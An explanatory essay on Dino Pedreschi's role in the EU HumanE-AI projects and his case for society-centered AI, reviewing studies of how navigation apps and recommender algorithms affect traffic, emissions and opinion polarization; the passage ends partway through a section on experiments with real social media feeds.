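# Dino Pedreschi, HumanE-AI-Net and the case for human-centered AI

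## Pedreschi and the two HumanE-AI projects

Dino Pedreschi is a professor of computer science at the University of Pisa. He works on data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, and on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. Between 2019 and 2024 he led Pisa's team in two European research projects, HumanE AI and its successor HumanE-AI-Net, which aimed to develop AI that makes people more capable instead of replacing them. Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated both projects.

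Pedreschi earned a doctorate at the University of Pisa in 1987. With Fosca Giannotti he leads the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which the university runs jointly with Italy's National Research Council (CNR). According to KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino*, he was a pioneer in mining records of people's movements and social ties, and in 2009 Google gave him a research award for work on mining data while protecting privacy. OECD.AI's *Dino Pedreschi* also lists work on methods for preventing discrimination, a risk whenever a system learns from unfair past decisions.

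Much of his later work concerns explanation. Many AI systems are "black boxes", whose users see a decision but not the reasons for it. In 2019 Pedreschi, Giannotti and four colleagues published two papers on explaining such decisions. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists both among HumanE AI's publications in *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans*. One deals with factual and counterfactual explanations. If a loan is refused, a factual explanation gives the rule behind the refusal, and a counterfactual one gives the change in the applicant's circumstances that would have reversed it.

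Three terms come up throughout. Human-centered AI is AI that extends what people can do while leaving them in control, and it is judged by how much it benefits them. A recommender is an AI system that suggests things to a user, such as films, routes, news stories or people to follow. Pedreschi uses "network effect" to mean a collective outcome that arises because many individual choices influence one another, such as a traffic jam that forms when thousands of drivers take the same recommended shortcut, though no single driver chose it. Economists often use the term more narrowly, for products that gain value as more people join.

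### The two projects

HumanE AI was a preparatory project. The Commission was looking for new "flagships", very large, long-running research programs, and paid groups of institutions to work out what one might contain. CORDIS's *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence* lists 35 partners from 17 countries, including four large industrial companies. Their job was to draft a research agenda and win scientific, industrial and political support for it. The EU contributed €999,250. Research.fi's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans*, a Finnish record of the grant, shows €208,750 for DFKI, €34,000 for CNR and €13,500 for the University of Pisa, whose share was a little over 1% of the total.

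Accounts of the project's dates differ. The University of Pisa lists it as running from 1 March 2019 to 29 February 2020. KDD Lab's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans* gives the end date as 30 April 2020, as do two other partners, Central European University and Umeå University (in *HumaneAI*). The later date is probably right, and the earlier one looks like the original end date before a two-month extension. The cover of the project's own concept report gives the dates as calendar year 2019. It also gives the grant number as 761758, which looks like a mistake because the grant record has 820437.

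The Commission funded the follow-on, HumanE-AI-Net, as a network of existing research centers rather than as a flagship. It drew the money from its budget for information and communication technologies and gave about twelve times as much as it had given the first project. DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020) lists 53 partners in 21 countries, among them Airbus, SAP, Philips and Thales. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants, but that count includes affiliated bodies that never signed the grant agreement and some partners that left early.

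The network ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to the Commission's data sheet in CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji* (the Polish edition of its closing article). University of Pisa's older *HumanE-AI-Net* gives the end date as 31 August 2023, which matches the three years DFKI announced at the launch. The data sheet puts the total cost at €12,135,769 and the EU's share at €11,996,875. Pisa gives the same figure for the EU's share, so the fourth year seems to have brought no new EU money.

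Pisa's share of that was €340,000, just under 3%. Over four years, this was €85,000 a year, enough to pay one or two researchers. CNR, the other parent institution of Pedreschi's laboratory, was a separate partner and had its own share.

### What the partners wanted

In CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration*, Lukowicz described the aim as something like a "cognitive exoskeleton" that lets people keep doing what they want to do, but with more strength. An earlier and more detailed version, Crowley and Lukowicz's *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (2019), set out five research challenges.

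1. Human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning. People should be able to follow what a system is doing while it does it, and to correct it with reasons ("this is wrong because…"). For this the plan proposes joining neural networks to symbolic knowledge, such as logical rules and stories, that people can read. Systems should also be able to express how uncertain they are.
2. Multimodal perception and modeling. Systems need to interpret scenes, actions, emotions and social signals in context. Training data is a large obstacle here, since labeling ten minutes of video in fine detail can take ten hours.
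3. Human-AI interaction and collaboration. This covers when a system should show its workings, how it should model its user, and how it should fit into social life. A health app should not recommend a walk just as the family sits down to dinner.
4. Societal awareness, which the plan also calls societal AI: the network effects of many people and many AI systems acting at once. This is the challenge closest to Pedreschi's own argument.
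5. Legal and ethical bases for responsible AI.

"European values" had a fairly concrete meaning here, starting with human control. Crowley and Lukowicz want users to understand what drives an interaction and to keep the final say over it. They also hold that AI systems are artifacts and cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, so people may delegate control to a machine but remain responsible. These two positions conflict somewhat, because someone who delegates control gives up the final say in at least some cases. In the plan, "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems is a problem for further research.

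The plan also called for contestability. People affected by an AI system's decisions should be able to challenge its design, operation and output, and whoever puts it on the market should be liable for it. For high-stakes decisions, Crowley and Lukowicz argue that nobody should adopt a predictive tool unless it can provide explanations for its output. They point to the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

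The most distinctive element is "legal protection by design", which means building the protection of fundamental rights into a system's architecture. Lawyers and engineers apply constitutional principles by asking whether each choice, such as the research design, the core code or the interfaces, allows for transparency and accountability. They apply specific statutes by turning legal norms into technical requirements. For example, the law entitles people to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, so the software must make withdrawal that easy. The norms come from enforceable law with a democratic mandate, not from the developers' own ethics. Crowley and Lukowicz distinguish this from "compliance by design", where software simply enforces a rule on its users, because legal protection by design must let people contest what the software does.

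According to TU Wien's *HumanE AI Network*, the network produced a tutorial for developers in 2020 on legal protection by design and another in 2021 on the proposed EU AI Act.

### Micro-projects

The 2019 plan proposed micro-projects to keep a network of more than fifty institutions from spending its money on meetings. In each one, a few researchers from several centers would work in one place for a limited time on a specific problem, and they would have to produce something tangible, such as a paper, a dataset or a demonstrator. Researchers would apply for funds through a light internal procedure, so they could take up a new problem without waiting years for the next funding round.

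HumanE-AI-Net ran largely on this model. In its summary of the first 18 months, CORDIS describes each micro-project as a cooperation of two or more partners, typically lasting one to four months. By then, the partners had begun nearly 70 micro-projects, and the project counted 82 publications. It is hard to know how much of that to credit to the grant, because the rules encouraged partners to bring in researchers from outside the consortium and work they were already doing elsewhere. The closing article mentions "an impressive number of publications" but gives no final totals.

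A revised research agenda from the same period changed the definition of trustworthiness. A system now counted as trustworthy if people, individually and as a society, felt they understood it and were comfortable trusting it. Meeting a technical specification was no longer enough. This standard gives users more weight than a checklist does, but it is riskier in one respect, because people can feel comfortable with a system they have misunderstood.

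The Commission's closing article highlights several practical results, including finer-grained air quality analysis, tools against disinformation and chatbots to help migrants with official forms. Its lead example is a system for pancreatic surgery, which DFKI developed with doctors at the Klinikum Saarbrücken hospital. The surgeon wears HoloLens glasses, which overlay a three-dimensional model of the patient's own vital structures on the real field of view. The software uses anatomical features as reference points to line the model up with the body. Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the visible* that the pancreas suits this method because it shifts and deforms little during an operation.

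DFKI reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* that the prototype successfully aligned and displayed the model in a patient study, and that the chief surgeon, Gregor Stavrou, used it in a very difficult tumor removal that involved rerouting a main artery. Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Perioperative Outcomes of Pancreatic Surgery with Wearable Augmented Reality Assistance System*, then examined its safety and its effect on patients' outcomes with a matched-pair analysis, which compares each patient with a similar one who did not have the treatment. Stavrou and Lukowicz co-authored both papers, so this evidence comes from the people who built and used the system.

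Lukowicz calls the operation "effectively a collaboration between AI and the surgeon". That description is generous even for a good display, since the surgeon still makes every decision and every cut. The surgeon's control also makes the system a clear example of what the network meant by human-centered AI. Most of the hard questions about control arise with systems that do more than this.

### What Pedreschi did

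The University of Pisa names Pedreschi as its team leader in both projects. In the 2020 position paper *The human and social dimension of AI*, he calls himself "a founding member of the HumanE AI network". Crowley and Lukowicz list him as one of fourteen contributors in the concept report, with CNR as his affiliation. Biographies use looser phrases that don't name a formal position, such as OECD.AI's "key figure".

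Pedreschi may have contributed more of the ideas than the budget suggests, but the evidence is indirect. The opening pages of the concept report's chapter on societal AI match the position paper almost word for word, though the "idiotic" crowd of the November 2019 report is "stupid" in the February 2020 paper. Crowley assembled the report from a writing team's input, so Pedreschi could have supplied the passage or borrowed it later for the paper. The two documents also share their paragraphs on explaining high-stakes decisions, and explanation is the other specialty of Pedreschi's laboratory, which makes it more likely that he supplied the text. But Giannotti also contributed, so either or both of them could have written it.

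Pedreschi pressed this idea within the project. In KDD Lab's *Dino Pedreschi interview @ Workshops to design a Human Centered AI roadmap*, he says that benefit to individuals and benefit to society are "two very different things".

Researchers outside Pisa also worked on it. AI4Europe's *Agent based modeling of the Human-AI ecosystem* describes a micro-project by Pierluigi Contucci of Bologna and János Kertész of Central European University. They modeled a mixed population of people and AI systems and looked for points where a small shift in conditions abruptly changes the whole population.

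### After August 2024

The network's most durable product may be the annual Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence conference, which it founded with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre and which first met in 2022. Lukowicz reasoned that a conference series would outlast the grant because scientific communities form around the places where they publish and meet. The organizers chose Pisa for the June 2025 conference, the fourth in the series. When the Commission published its closing article in January 2025, the project team was also preparing a practitioners' handbook on collaborative AI.

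In Italy the work continued through Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a national partnership that draws on the EU's post-pandemic recovery money. KDD Lab names Pedreschi as the coordinator of FAIR's "Human-centered AI" strand. FAIR held the strand's first workshop in Pisa in February 2024, in partnership with the HumanE-AI network, and brought together researchers from the university, CNR and the Scuola Normale Superiore, Pisa's elite graduate school. FAIR's *Round table of WP leaders* lists Pedreschi among the leaders of FAIR's work packages. The round table discussed generative AI, which is also the subject of a January 2025 post on Pedreschi's OECD.AI page. The post asks whether the companies that provide AI content should also be responsible for detecting it.

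## Pedreschi's argument for human-centered and society-centered AI

Pedreschi's argument starts with one person making a decision with the help of AI and ends with a call to change who owns the big online platforms. He made the early parts of the argument under his own name, in his 2020 position paper and in an interview for the HumanE AI roadmap workshops. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) took it further, but that paper has 17 authors, including Lukowicz, so some of it may not be Pedreschi's personal view.

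### The individual decision

Pedreschi presented the position paper to the OECD's network of AI experts in February 2020. The European Parliament then published it as an annex to a study of AI in e-commerce. In that study, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Pedreschi and Miliou (2020) urged support for explainable AI as a defense against discrimination and manipulation. They also wanted "societal-aware" AI to counter polarization, monopoly and excessive inequality.

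The position paper begins with high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, justice and hiring. A person making such a decision draws on several sources of information, and an AI tool is only one of them. Pedreschi therefore wants to judge the whole process by the quality of the final decision, rather than the tool alone by its accuracy.

An invented example shows why the accuracy of a tool and the accuracy of decisions made with it can differ. Suppose a doctor has to say whether each of 100 patients has a disease. The doctor alone would be right 85 times, and the tool alone 90 times. If the doctor overrules the tool only in the 10 cases where it is wrong, all 100 decisions are right. If the doctor instead overrules it only in 10 cases where it is right, 80 decisions are right, fewer than the doctor would have got right alone. The tool is 90% accurate in both cases, so the difference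 depends on whether the doctor can tell when to trust it.

Explanations are supposed to give the doctor that ability. In Pedreschi's account, an explanation separates the technical details that a decision maker can safely ignore from what they need to know to make an informed choice. The doctor probably doesn't need to know how the tool weighs each pixel of a scan, but does need to know that it learned from very few patients of this age. Factual and counterfactual explanations can both serve this purpose, in text, pictures or any other form that people understand. The person remains ultimately responsible for the decision.

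This definition is useful because it ties explanation to a purpose. It also leaves a hard problem open, since someone other than the doctor has to draw the boundary. The doctor is responsible for the result but can't easily check whether it was safe to ignore something they never saw. Making sellers liable for their systems, as demanded in the HumanE AI plan, would spread some of that responsibility.

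Pedreschi contrasts AI that empowers people with AI that replaces them or reduces their autonomy, so he means the person's autonomy, not the system's. On that wording, a system that works with little supervision isn't necessarily bad; that depends on whether people end up better able to make informed choices. The phrase "autonomy-maximizing AI" does not appear in his texts or in the papers he co-authored.

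### The crowd

Pedreschi next argues that even if every AI system met this standard, the outcome could still be bad, because "a crowd of (interacting) intelligent individuals is not necessarily an intelligent crowd". His main example is a traffic jam on a recommended shortcut, where every driver received sensible advice and could easily understand the reason for it. He also lists slower effects, such as drivers learning to avoid a poor neighborhood altogether, which takes business away from it.

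Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning. The highway always takes 30 minutes. A back road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. An app that shows everyone the faster route will keep sending drivers to the back road until all 1,000 are on it, at which point it also takes 30 minutes. If only 500 drivers used the back road, they would arrive in 20 minutes while the rest still took 30. The average would fall to 25 minutes, and nobody would be worse off.

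The app in this example never gives a driver a wrong answer. "This road is faster right now" is true until the last driver joins, so a better explanation wouldn't help. The harm depends on what everyone else is doing, which is why Pedreschi thinks making individuals better informed cannot be the whole solution.

To get the better result, though, the app has to keep half of the drivers on the slower road. In *Social AI and the Challenges of the Human-AI Ecosystem*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) want users to understand and accept recommendations that may be worse for them individually if the result is better for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with human-centered AI in its simplest form, where a system serves its user and the user stays in control. A driver in a hurry can ignore the app, and if enough drivers do, the benefit disappears.

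It also raises the question of who chooses the collective goal. The 2023 paper leaves that to society and suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, with their 169 targets, as a source of things to measure. The targets help somewhat in choosing between, say, less pollution and shorter journeys, but they don't settle which drivers should take the slow road.

Pedreschi thinks some network effects can be beneficial. In the interview published by KDD Lab, he talks about finding the right ones, so that people act as "an intelligent crowd" and reach common goals such as smooth traffic and working democracy.

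### The feedback loop

The position paper is mostly about many people acting at once. The later papers also cover what happens over time, when companies train recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. Pedreschi and colleagues call this the human-AI feedback loop, and it is the core of their idea of "coevolution".

A music service can illustrate one cycle. A listener plays a few popular songs and skips the others. The service records this, and the company trains its recommender on millions of such records. The recommender then puts similar popular songs at the top of the listener's screen, and the listener plays some of them, partly because they are at the top. The service records these plays too, and the next round of training uses them as evidence of what the listener likes, although the recommender helped to produce them.

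The 2025 paper describes a more worrying case, a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A system sends officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers discover more crime where they patrol, their reports go back into the system, and it sends more officers to the same places. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime looks nothing like the historical one. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes the system less likely to send officers to a district as it receives reports of crimes they discovered there.

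More accurate recommendations don't necessarily help. The paper also cites a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a recommender with perfect accuracy quickly narrowed users' interests. Adding some randomness to users' choices and enlarging the pool of items slowed the narrowing. If the result holds on real platforms, a recommender could be harmful partly because it predicts what people want so well.

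People have always taken advice from librarians, friends and advertisements, so the authors need to show that something here is new. They name five features that AI recommenders have magnified at the same time:

- Pervasiveness: recommenders are now a standard part of online platforms, from social media to shops and maps.
- Persuasiveness: detailed data about each person's choices makes suggestions highly personal.
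- Traceability: the platforms keep a lasting record of what they suggested and what people then chose.
- Speed: companies can retrain a system with little or no human oversight, and it makes new suggestions at once.
- Complexity: enormous numbers of users and products interact.

These are differences of degree, and Pedreschi and his coauthors don't try to measure them. Traceability probably matters most to the argument. A television advertiser could not record how each viewer responded and then change the next advertisement for that viewer. Without such records, there would be very little data to train a recommender on, and the loop would be much weaker.

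Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that only a handful of studies deal directly with the feedback loop between users and recommenders. The available data usually include what people chose but not what the platform had just recommended, and outsiders don't know how often companies retrain their systems. To study the loop properly, researchers would need a record of the recommendations, users' reactions and each retraining. They could then check, for example, whether the variety of products people buy shrinks from one retraining to the next. Pedreschi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether recommenders worsen or reduce unwanted collective outcomes. Their paper makes a stronger case for studying the loop than for concluding that it does harm.

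Generative AI fits the same pattern. Pedreschi and his colleagues use "recommender" broadly enough to include chatbots, and they describe a loop in which language models learn from web pages written by other language models. Studies they cite found that this can make the resulting text less varied. In the 2023 preprint, they attribute this risk to the way the models pick each word according to its probability, which favors common phrasing. They also see possible benefits. More standard language can make communication easier, and models might help keep endangered languages in use if they can produce good material in them.

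In a second loop, companies use people's reactions to a model's answers to improve the next version, whose answers then influence the feedback people give. Pedreschi and his co-authors say less about systems that mainly serve one person at a time, such as medical tools, tutors and self-driving cars. In 2024 they did not think these systems had the reach of the big platforms, but they expected similar loops if the systems spread.

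### Why human-centered AI was not enough

Pedreschi and colleagues think AI research is still too individualistic. Researchers usually study a machine as a solitary agent, and companies design recommenders to maximize each user's satisfaction and their own profit. Making such a system explainable, or leaving the user in control of it, improves that user's relationship with the machine, but the design still doesn't account for the effects on everyone else.

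They therefore propose society-centered AI. From human-centered AI they keep the concern that the feedback loop might reduce people's well-being. They also borrow from research on collective intelligence, which studies how groups can solve problems well, the hope that people and recommenders could steer each other towards good outcomes. To these they add three claims:

1. The loop affects the well-being of society as well as of individuals.
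2. Managing it requires new scientific methods.
3. Science and technology cannot solve the problem without legal and political intervention.

The first two were not new to the HumanE AI project. Its 2019 plan included societal AI among its five research challenges and called for AI that balances individual needs against the common good. So the 2025 paper criticizes a narrower kind of human-centered AI than the one Pedreschi and Lukowicz had been working on.

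The third claim is a bigger change. By 2025, Pedreschi and his co-authors had concluded that more AI could not manage the loop alone. Crowley and Lukowicz had concentrated on technical answers in their earlier chapter on societal AI. They wanted rules of interaction that would lead self-interested people and machines to a fair result without much loss of efficiency, and AI participants that would help people learn to cooperate. They also suggested controlled experiments with competing technologies to find which best fit European values.

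The proposed research field was called "societal AI" in 2019 and 2020, and "Social AI" in the first version of the joint paper in 2023. A later draft used "Coevolution AI", which became "human-AI coevolution" in the journal version. The subject also changed. Pedreschi's 2020 paper is about crowds and does not discuss retraining. The 2023 version of the joint paper adds the feedback loop, and the 2025 version makes it central and adds the ownership of platforms.

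It is hard to say how much of this last part comes from Pedreschi. The journal's list of contributions credits him with helping to develop the ideas and write the first draft, along with Pappalardo, Tina Eliassi-Rad, János Kertész and Alistair Knott. It credits Lukowicz only with validation and funding. Emanuele Ferragina of Sciences Po joined after the 2023 version as one of three corresponding authors and is credited with work on the concepts. The published paper adds a discussion of capitalism, Marx and inequality that may well have come from Ferragina, though Pedreschi endorsed it as a co-author.

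### The proposed remedies

When asked in the KDD Lab interview what he would do with a lot of resources, Pedreschi proposed a "platform for democracy". It would show people many views on any controversial issue and help them become better informed, more open to one another and better at making decisions together on problems such as climate change and inequality. He doesn't say who would own or run it.

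Polis, an online discussion platform that Taiwan has used for public consultations, comes fairly close. As Pedreschi and colleagues describe it, users post opinions and agree or disagree with other people's, and the software maps the groups that emerge. It gives the most visibility to comments that win support across different groups, which makes provocative comments less prominent. Audrey Tang, who helped create the Taiwanese consultations, said that within three or four weeks most people agree on most of the statements.

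That is encouraging, but it comes from someone closely involved. Polis also rewards agreement, while Pedreschi wants a platform that supports a diversity of opinions. A minority view that never wins support from other groups could be hard to find on Polis even if it is correct.

In their joint papers, Pedreschi and his colleagues ask for access to the platforms. Companies regularly test different recommenders on different groups of users, but they rarely publish the results, partly to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Pedreschi and his colleagues suggest software interfaces that would let outside researchers adjust a recommender's settings and compare groups of users themselves. Researchers could then test what causes what, so they would learn much more than they could from a copy of the platform's data. They would also be experimenting on the public, and Pedreschi and his colleagues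 don't explain who would approve the experiments.

They thought the EU's Digital Services Act, which places special duties on very large online platforms, might help with access. But when they revised the paper in September 2024, they were still unsure how approved researchers would get into privately owned systems.

Pedreschi and his co-authors also propose impact evaluation. Governments already deal with pollution and the side effects of drugs, harms that producers would otherwise leave to other people. The proposal takes a similar approach to feedback loops, with companies checking the collective effects of their recommenders. But it only calls for governments to "foster a culture" of evaluation, which is much weaker than drug rules, which require companies to show evidence of safety before they can sell a drug.

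In November 2023, Pedreschi signed *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter asking the Italian government to back binding rules for large generative models in the EU's AI Act. The signatories argued that without such rules, small European companies would bear the whole burden of complying with the law without any control over the models inside their products. They considered voluntary codes insufficient because nobody could enforce them.

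In September 2025, Pedreschi was among the first 200 backers of an appeal for a binding international agreement on unacceptable uses of AI. The appeal called for clear, verifiable limits with strong enforcement by 2026, according to the University of Pisa's *Global appeal at the UN to set limits on AI*. According to the university's *Department of Computer Science* page, he will also help draft the AI Act's code of practice on making AI-generated content recognizable.

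### Who should own the recommenders

In their most radical proposal, Pedreschi and colleagues call for political intervention to spread ownership of the "means of recommendation" among many smaller companies and society more broadly. The term, after Marx's means of production, refers to the platforms whose recommenders reach the most people. They argue that a few large companies now run these platforms for profit.

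A feedback loop doesn't show that this is necessary. Anyone who trains a recommender on choices it has influenced creates such a loop, including a public broadcaster or a small cooperative. Pedreschi and his coauthors themselves expect the challenges they describe to persist even if platforms become decentralized and users own their data and AI agents.

Splitting up the owners could make some problems harder to solve. In the traffic example, replacing one app with ten would change nothing if each still showed its users the faster road. A single company could keep half the drivers on the highway by changing its software, but ten competitors would have to coordinate, and each would be tempted to offer its own customers the faster road. Pedreschi and colleagues made the related point in a 2023 footnote that a single algorithm is easy to modify, even if its effects are widespread. The correction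 for predictive policing also changed the algorithm and did not involve ownership.

The argument needs two more premises to get from the loop to ownership. The first is that companies will not voluntarily give up a profitable design. This is plausible, and the 2023 paper observes that measures of individual engagement still seemed to dominate even though Meta claimed to promote "meaningful interactions". The second is that regulation cannot make companies give it up. The paper gives little support for this, and its proposals for access and impact evaluation assume that governments can influence private platforms. It also says that a systematic analysis of ownership and influence is beyond its scope.

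A better argument for spreading ownership is that a handful of companies should not have so much influence over what people see, read and buy. This argument about concentrated power would apply even if nobody ever retrained a recommender, but it needs separate evidence about what smaller or public owners would do differently. Access for researchers would help here too, because they could compare similar recommenders under different owners to see whether ownership changes the results.

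## Whether individually useful AI produces collective harm

Pedreschi's case for society-centered AI depends on the factual claim that AI can give each user good advice and still make things worse for people as a group. "Worse" could mean worse than if nobody used the AI, or only worse than if the AI took everyone into account. The second, weaker claim is a reason to improve a navigation app, but not to regret having it. Pedreschi and his colleagues have tested the claim mainly on traffic and the spread of opinions.

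### Traffic

*Navigation Apps and Urban Sustainability* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. On some days residents couldn't get out of their driveways, and the police closed dozens of streets at rush hour to everyone except people who lived or worked in the town. The apps clearly harmed Leonia, but we can't tell from this account whether the drivers saved more time than the residents lost.

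In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Pedreschi and three colleagues in Pisa, Giuliano Cornacchia, Mirco Nanni and Luca Pappalardo, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome to measure the overall effect. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate where trips start and end, then requested routes from six services run by Bing, Google, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following a service's advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and ran each step ten times with different cars. The remaining cars took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly.

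Their main measure, route diversity, is the number of road segments that at least one car uses. It rose very slightly until between a quarter and a half of drivers followed a service, and then fell. When every driver followed one, it was lower than when none did, by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. Emissions also shifted onto the biggest roads, exposing people who live beside them to more of the emissions. Highways and main arteries make up about 6% of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

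Total emissions are a better test of harm, and there the results were mixed. In light traffic the services usually cut emissions. In heavy traffic, the outcome depended on the city:

- In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers used a service, depending on which one. Beyond certain levels of use, four of the six services pushed emissions above the level with no navigation at all, by 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route option and 9.1% for Bing Maps.
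- In Florence, the savings peaked when 70–80% of drivers used a service and then shrank.
- In Milan, emissions kept falling with Google Maps and TomTom until every driver used them, and ended up 19–22% lower. With Bing Maps and Mapbox, the savings peaked at 60–70% and then shrank.

In heavy traffic, the strong version of the claim held only in Rome, and even the weak version failed for some services in Milan. TomTom's eco-routing option followed much the same pattern as the others, which supports Pedreschi's point that a route can be green for one driver but not when thousands take it.

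The simulation's design partly explains the fall in route diversity. For each driver without a service, the simulator multiplies the expected time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing the fastest route, so two such drivers making the same trip will often take different routes. If they all start following similar advice, the number of roads in use will almost certainly fall. Cornacchia and colleagues got consistent results with more and with less randomness, but data on real drivers would be needed to establish how widely they spread out without an app.

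Less diversity isn't always harmful. On an artificial street grid with a single stream of traffic, both route diversity and emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. Emissions leveled off only when a second stream crossed the first.

Cornacchia and colleagues think they probably underestimated the real impact, since their simulation leaves out the feedback loop between traffic and recommendations. They could be right, but the omission could also have led them to overestimate the impact. They requested routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so their simulated services couldn't steer drivers around a jam that was just forming.

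*Navigation Apps and Urban Sustainability*, an earlier study by the group, simulated 15,000 cars in Milan with route advice from OpenStreetMap or TomTom. Emissions were highest when either no cars or all cars followed the advice, and lowest when about 50% did. In the later study, TomTom's services did best in Milan at 100%. The two studies share authors, a simulator and a city, so the threshold must depend heavily on the details of the set-up, and 50% is not a general rule.

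The earlier paper also proposed a remedy. Adding some randomness to the recommended routes would give drivers making the same trip different routes, each slightly slower than the best one. In preliminary simulations, more randomness in the cars' paths meant shorter journeys and lower emissions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also covers METIS, a routing method that Cornacchia and colleagues tested in simulations of the same three cities. METIS spread traffic more evenly than other leading methods and cut emissions considerably.

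Google has since tried something similar on real roads, in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). In each city, Google picked about 100 congested road segments and changed its routing algorithm to prefer alternatives with similar travel times. It turned the change on and off citywide on alternating days. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips, but median speeds on the chosen segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars, speeds rose by around 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times.

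These gains are small, and Google was testing its own product. Still, this is the best evidence for the weak version of the claim, because it comes from real drivers and shows that ordinary routing had missed a collective benefit. The conflict between the individual and the group also looks milder here than in the invented example of the back road, since the diverted drivers' routes took about as long. The experiment had no condition without navigation, so it doesn't show whether the cities would be better off without navigation.

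The traffic work fits HumanE-AI-Net's agenda, but it isn't clear that the network paid for any of it. AI4Europe's *Impact of Navigation Systems on Urban Sustainability* describes a project on the same subject without mentioning the network. In the three-city paper, Pedreschi and Nanni say their funding came from FAIR, the Italian partnership.

### Opinions

Pedreschi's second example is a mathematical model of how people influence one another online. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) simulates 500 people, each with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step two people meet. If their opinions differ by no more than a fixed tolerance, both move to the average of the two, and otherwise neither changes.

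In the original model, which Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, people meet at random. Sîrbu and colleagues added a platform that favors pairing people with similar opinions. After picking one person, it picks a partner with a probability proportional to *d*^(−γ), where *d* is the distance between their opinions and γ (gamma) is the strength of the bias.

Suppose the person is at 0.5 and has two possible partners, at 0.6 and 0.9. The distances are 0.1 and 0.4. With γ = 0 the distances don't matter, and each partner has a 50% chance of being chosen. With γ = 1 the weights are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the nearer partner's chance is 10/12.5, or 80%. With γ = 2 the weights are 100 and 6.25, and the nearer partner's chance rises to about 94%.

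The bias increased both the number of opinion groups and the average distance between people's opinions. Sîrbu and colleagues counted the groups in a way that gives small ones less weight. With a tolerance of 0.32, everyone ended up in one group when there was no bias, but the average was close to two groups at γ = 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.35, new groups began to appear at about γ = 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, there were two groups without bias, and the number rose towards three as the bias increased.

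The bias also made opinions slower to settle, because a meeting between similar people changes very little. In the example, meeting the nearer partner moves the person from 0.5 to 0.55, while meeting the farther one, if the tolerance allows it, moves them to 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.4, the time to settle grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), which makes it about 2.7 times as long at γ = 1 as with no bias, and about 140 times as long at γ = 1.6. Even when Sîrbu and colleagues removed the tolerance limit, so that anyone could influence anyone, agreement came so slowly that they doubted a real population would ever reach it.

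The slowdown seems the more robust result because it doesn't depend on people ignoring distant views, but it does assume that people who influence each other always move closer together. Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that if arguing with an opponent can drive people further apart, a platform that keeps opponents away from each other might make agreement easier. They also point out that random changes of mind can help a population reach consensus, and that the groups in their model never change once formed. They considered the link between recommenders and polarization still unproven.

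HumanE-AI-Net funded an extension of the model as a micro-project. According to AI4Europe's *Algorithmic bias and media effects*, Giulio Rossetti of CNR, János Kertész and Alina Sîrbu added news media that also influence people's opinions. Most of their simulations started with invented populations, but one used a real network of Italian Twitter users who had argued over whether footballers should take the knee at the 2020 European Championship. Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues reported in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* that the simulated bias reduced polarization when the simulation started from those users' connections and opinions. This result covers only one network and one topic, but it means that the direction of the effect, not only its size, can depend on a population's starting conditions.

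Pedreschi took part in another micro-project, which aimed to build a less biased news recommender for Europe. AI4Europe's *pluralistic recommendation news* describes how the team collected millions of articles, labeled each with the political leaning of its outlet, and trained a classifier to predict an article's leaning. Using explanation methods, the team found that the classifier had learned to recognize the outlet instead. They planned to try again without articles on subjects such as sports and gossip. The failure showed that explainable AI is useful for catching such errors, and that a recommender can't balance political views until someone can measure them reliably.

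### Experiments on real feeds

A skeptic could say that researchers only learn from a simulation what its assumptions imply. If simulated people's opinions converge only when they meet, and the platform keeps them from meeting, division follows almost automatically. The important question is whether real feeds change real opinions, and experiments have often found small effects or none.

Some of the best-known experiments are now several years old. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline. It found that the ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This finding concerns what people saw and doesn't show whether their beliefs changed.

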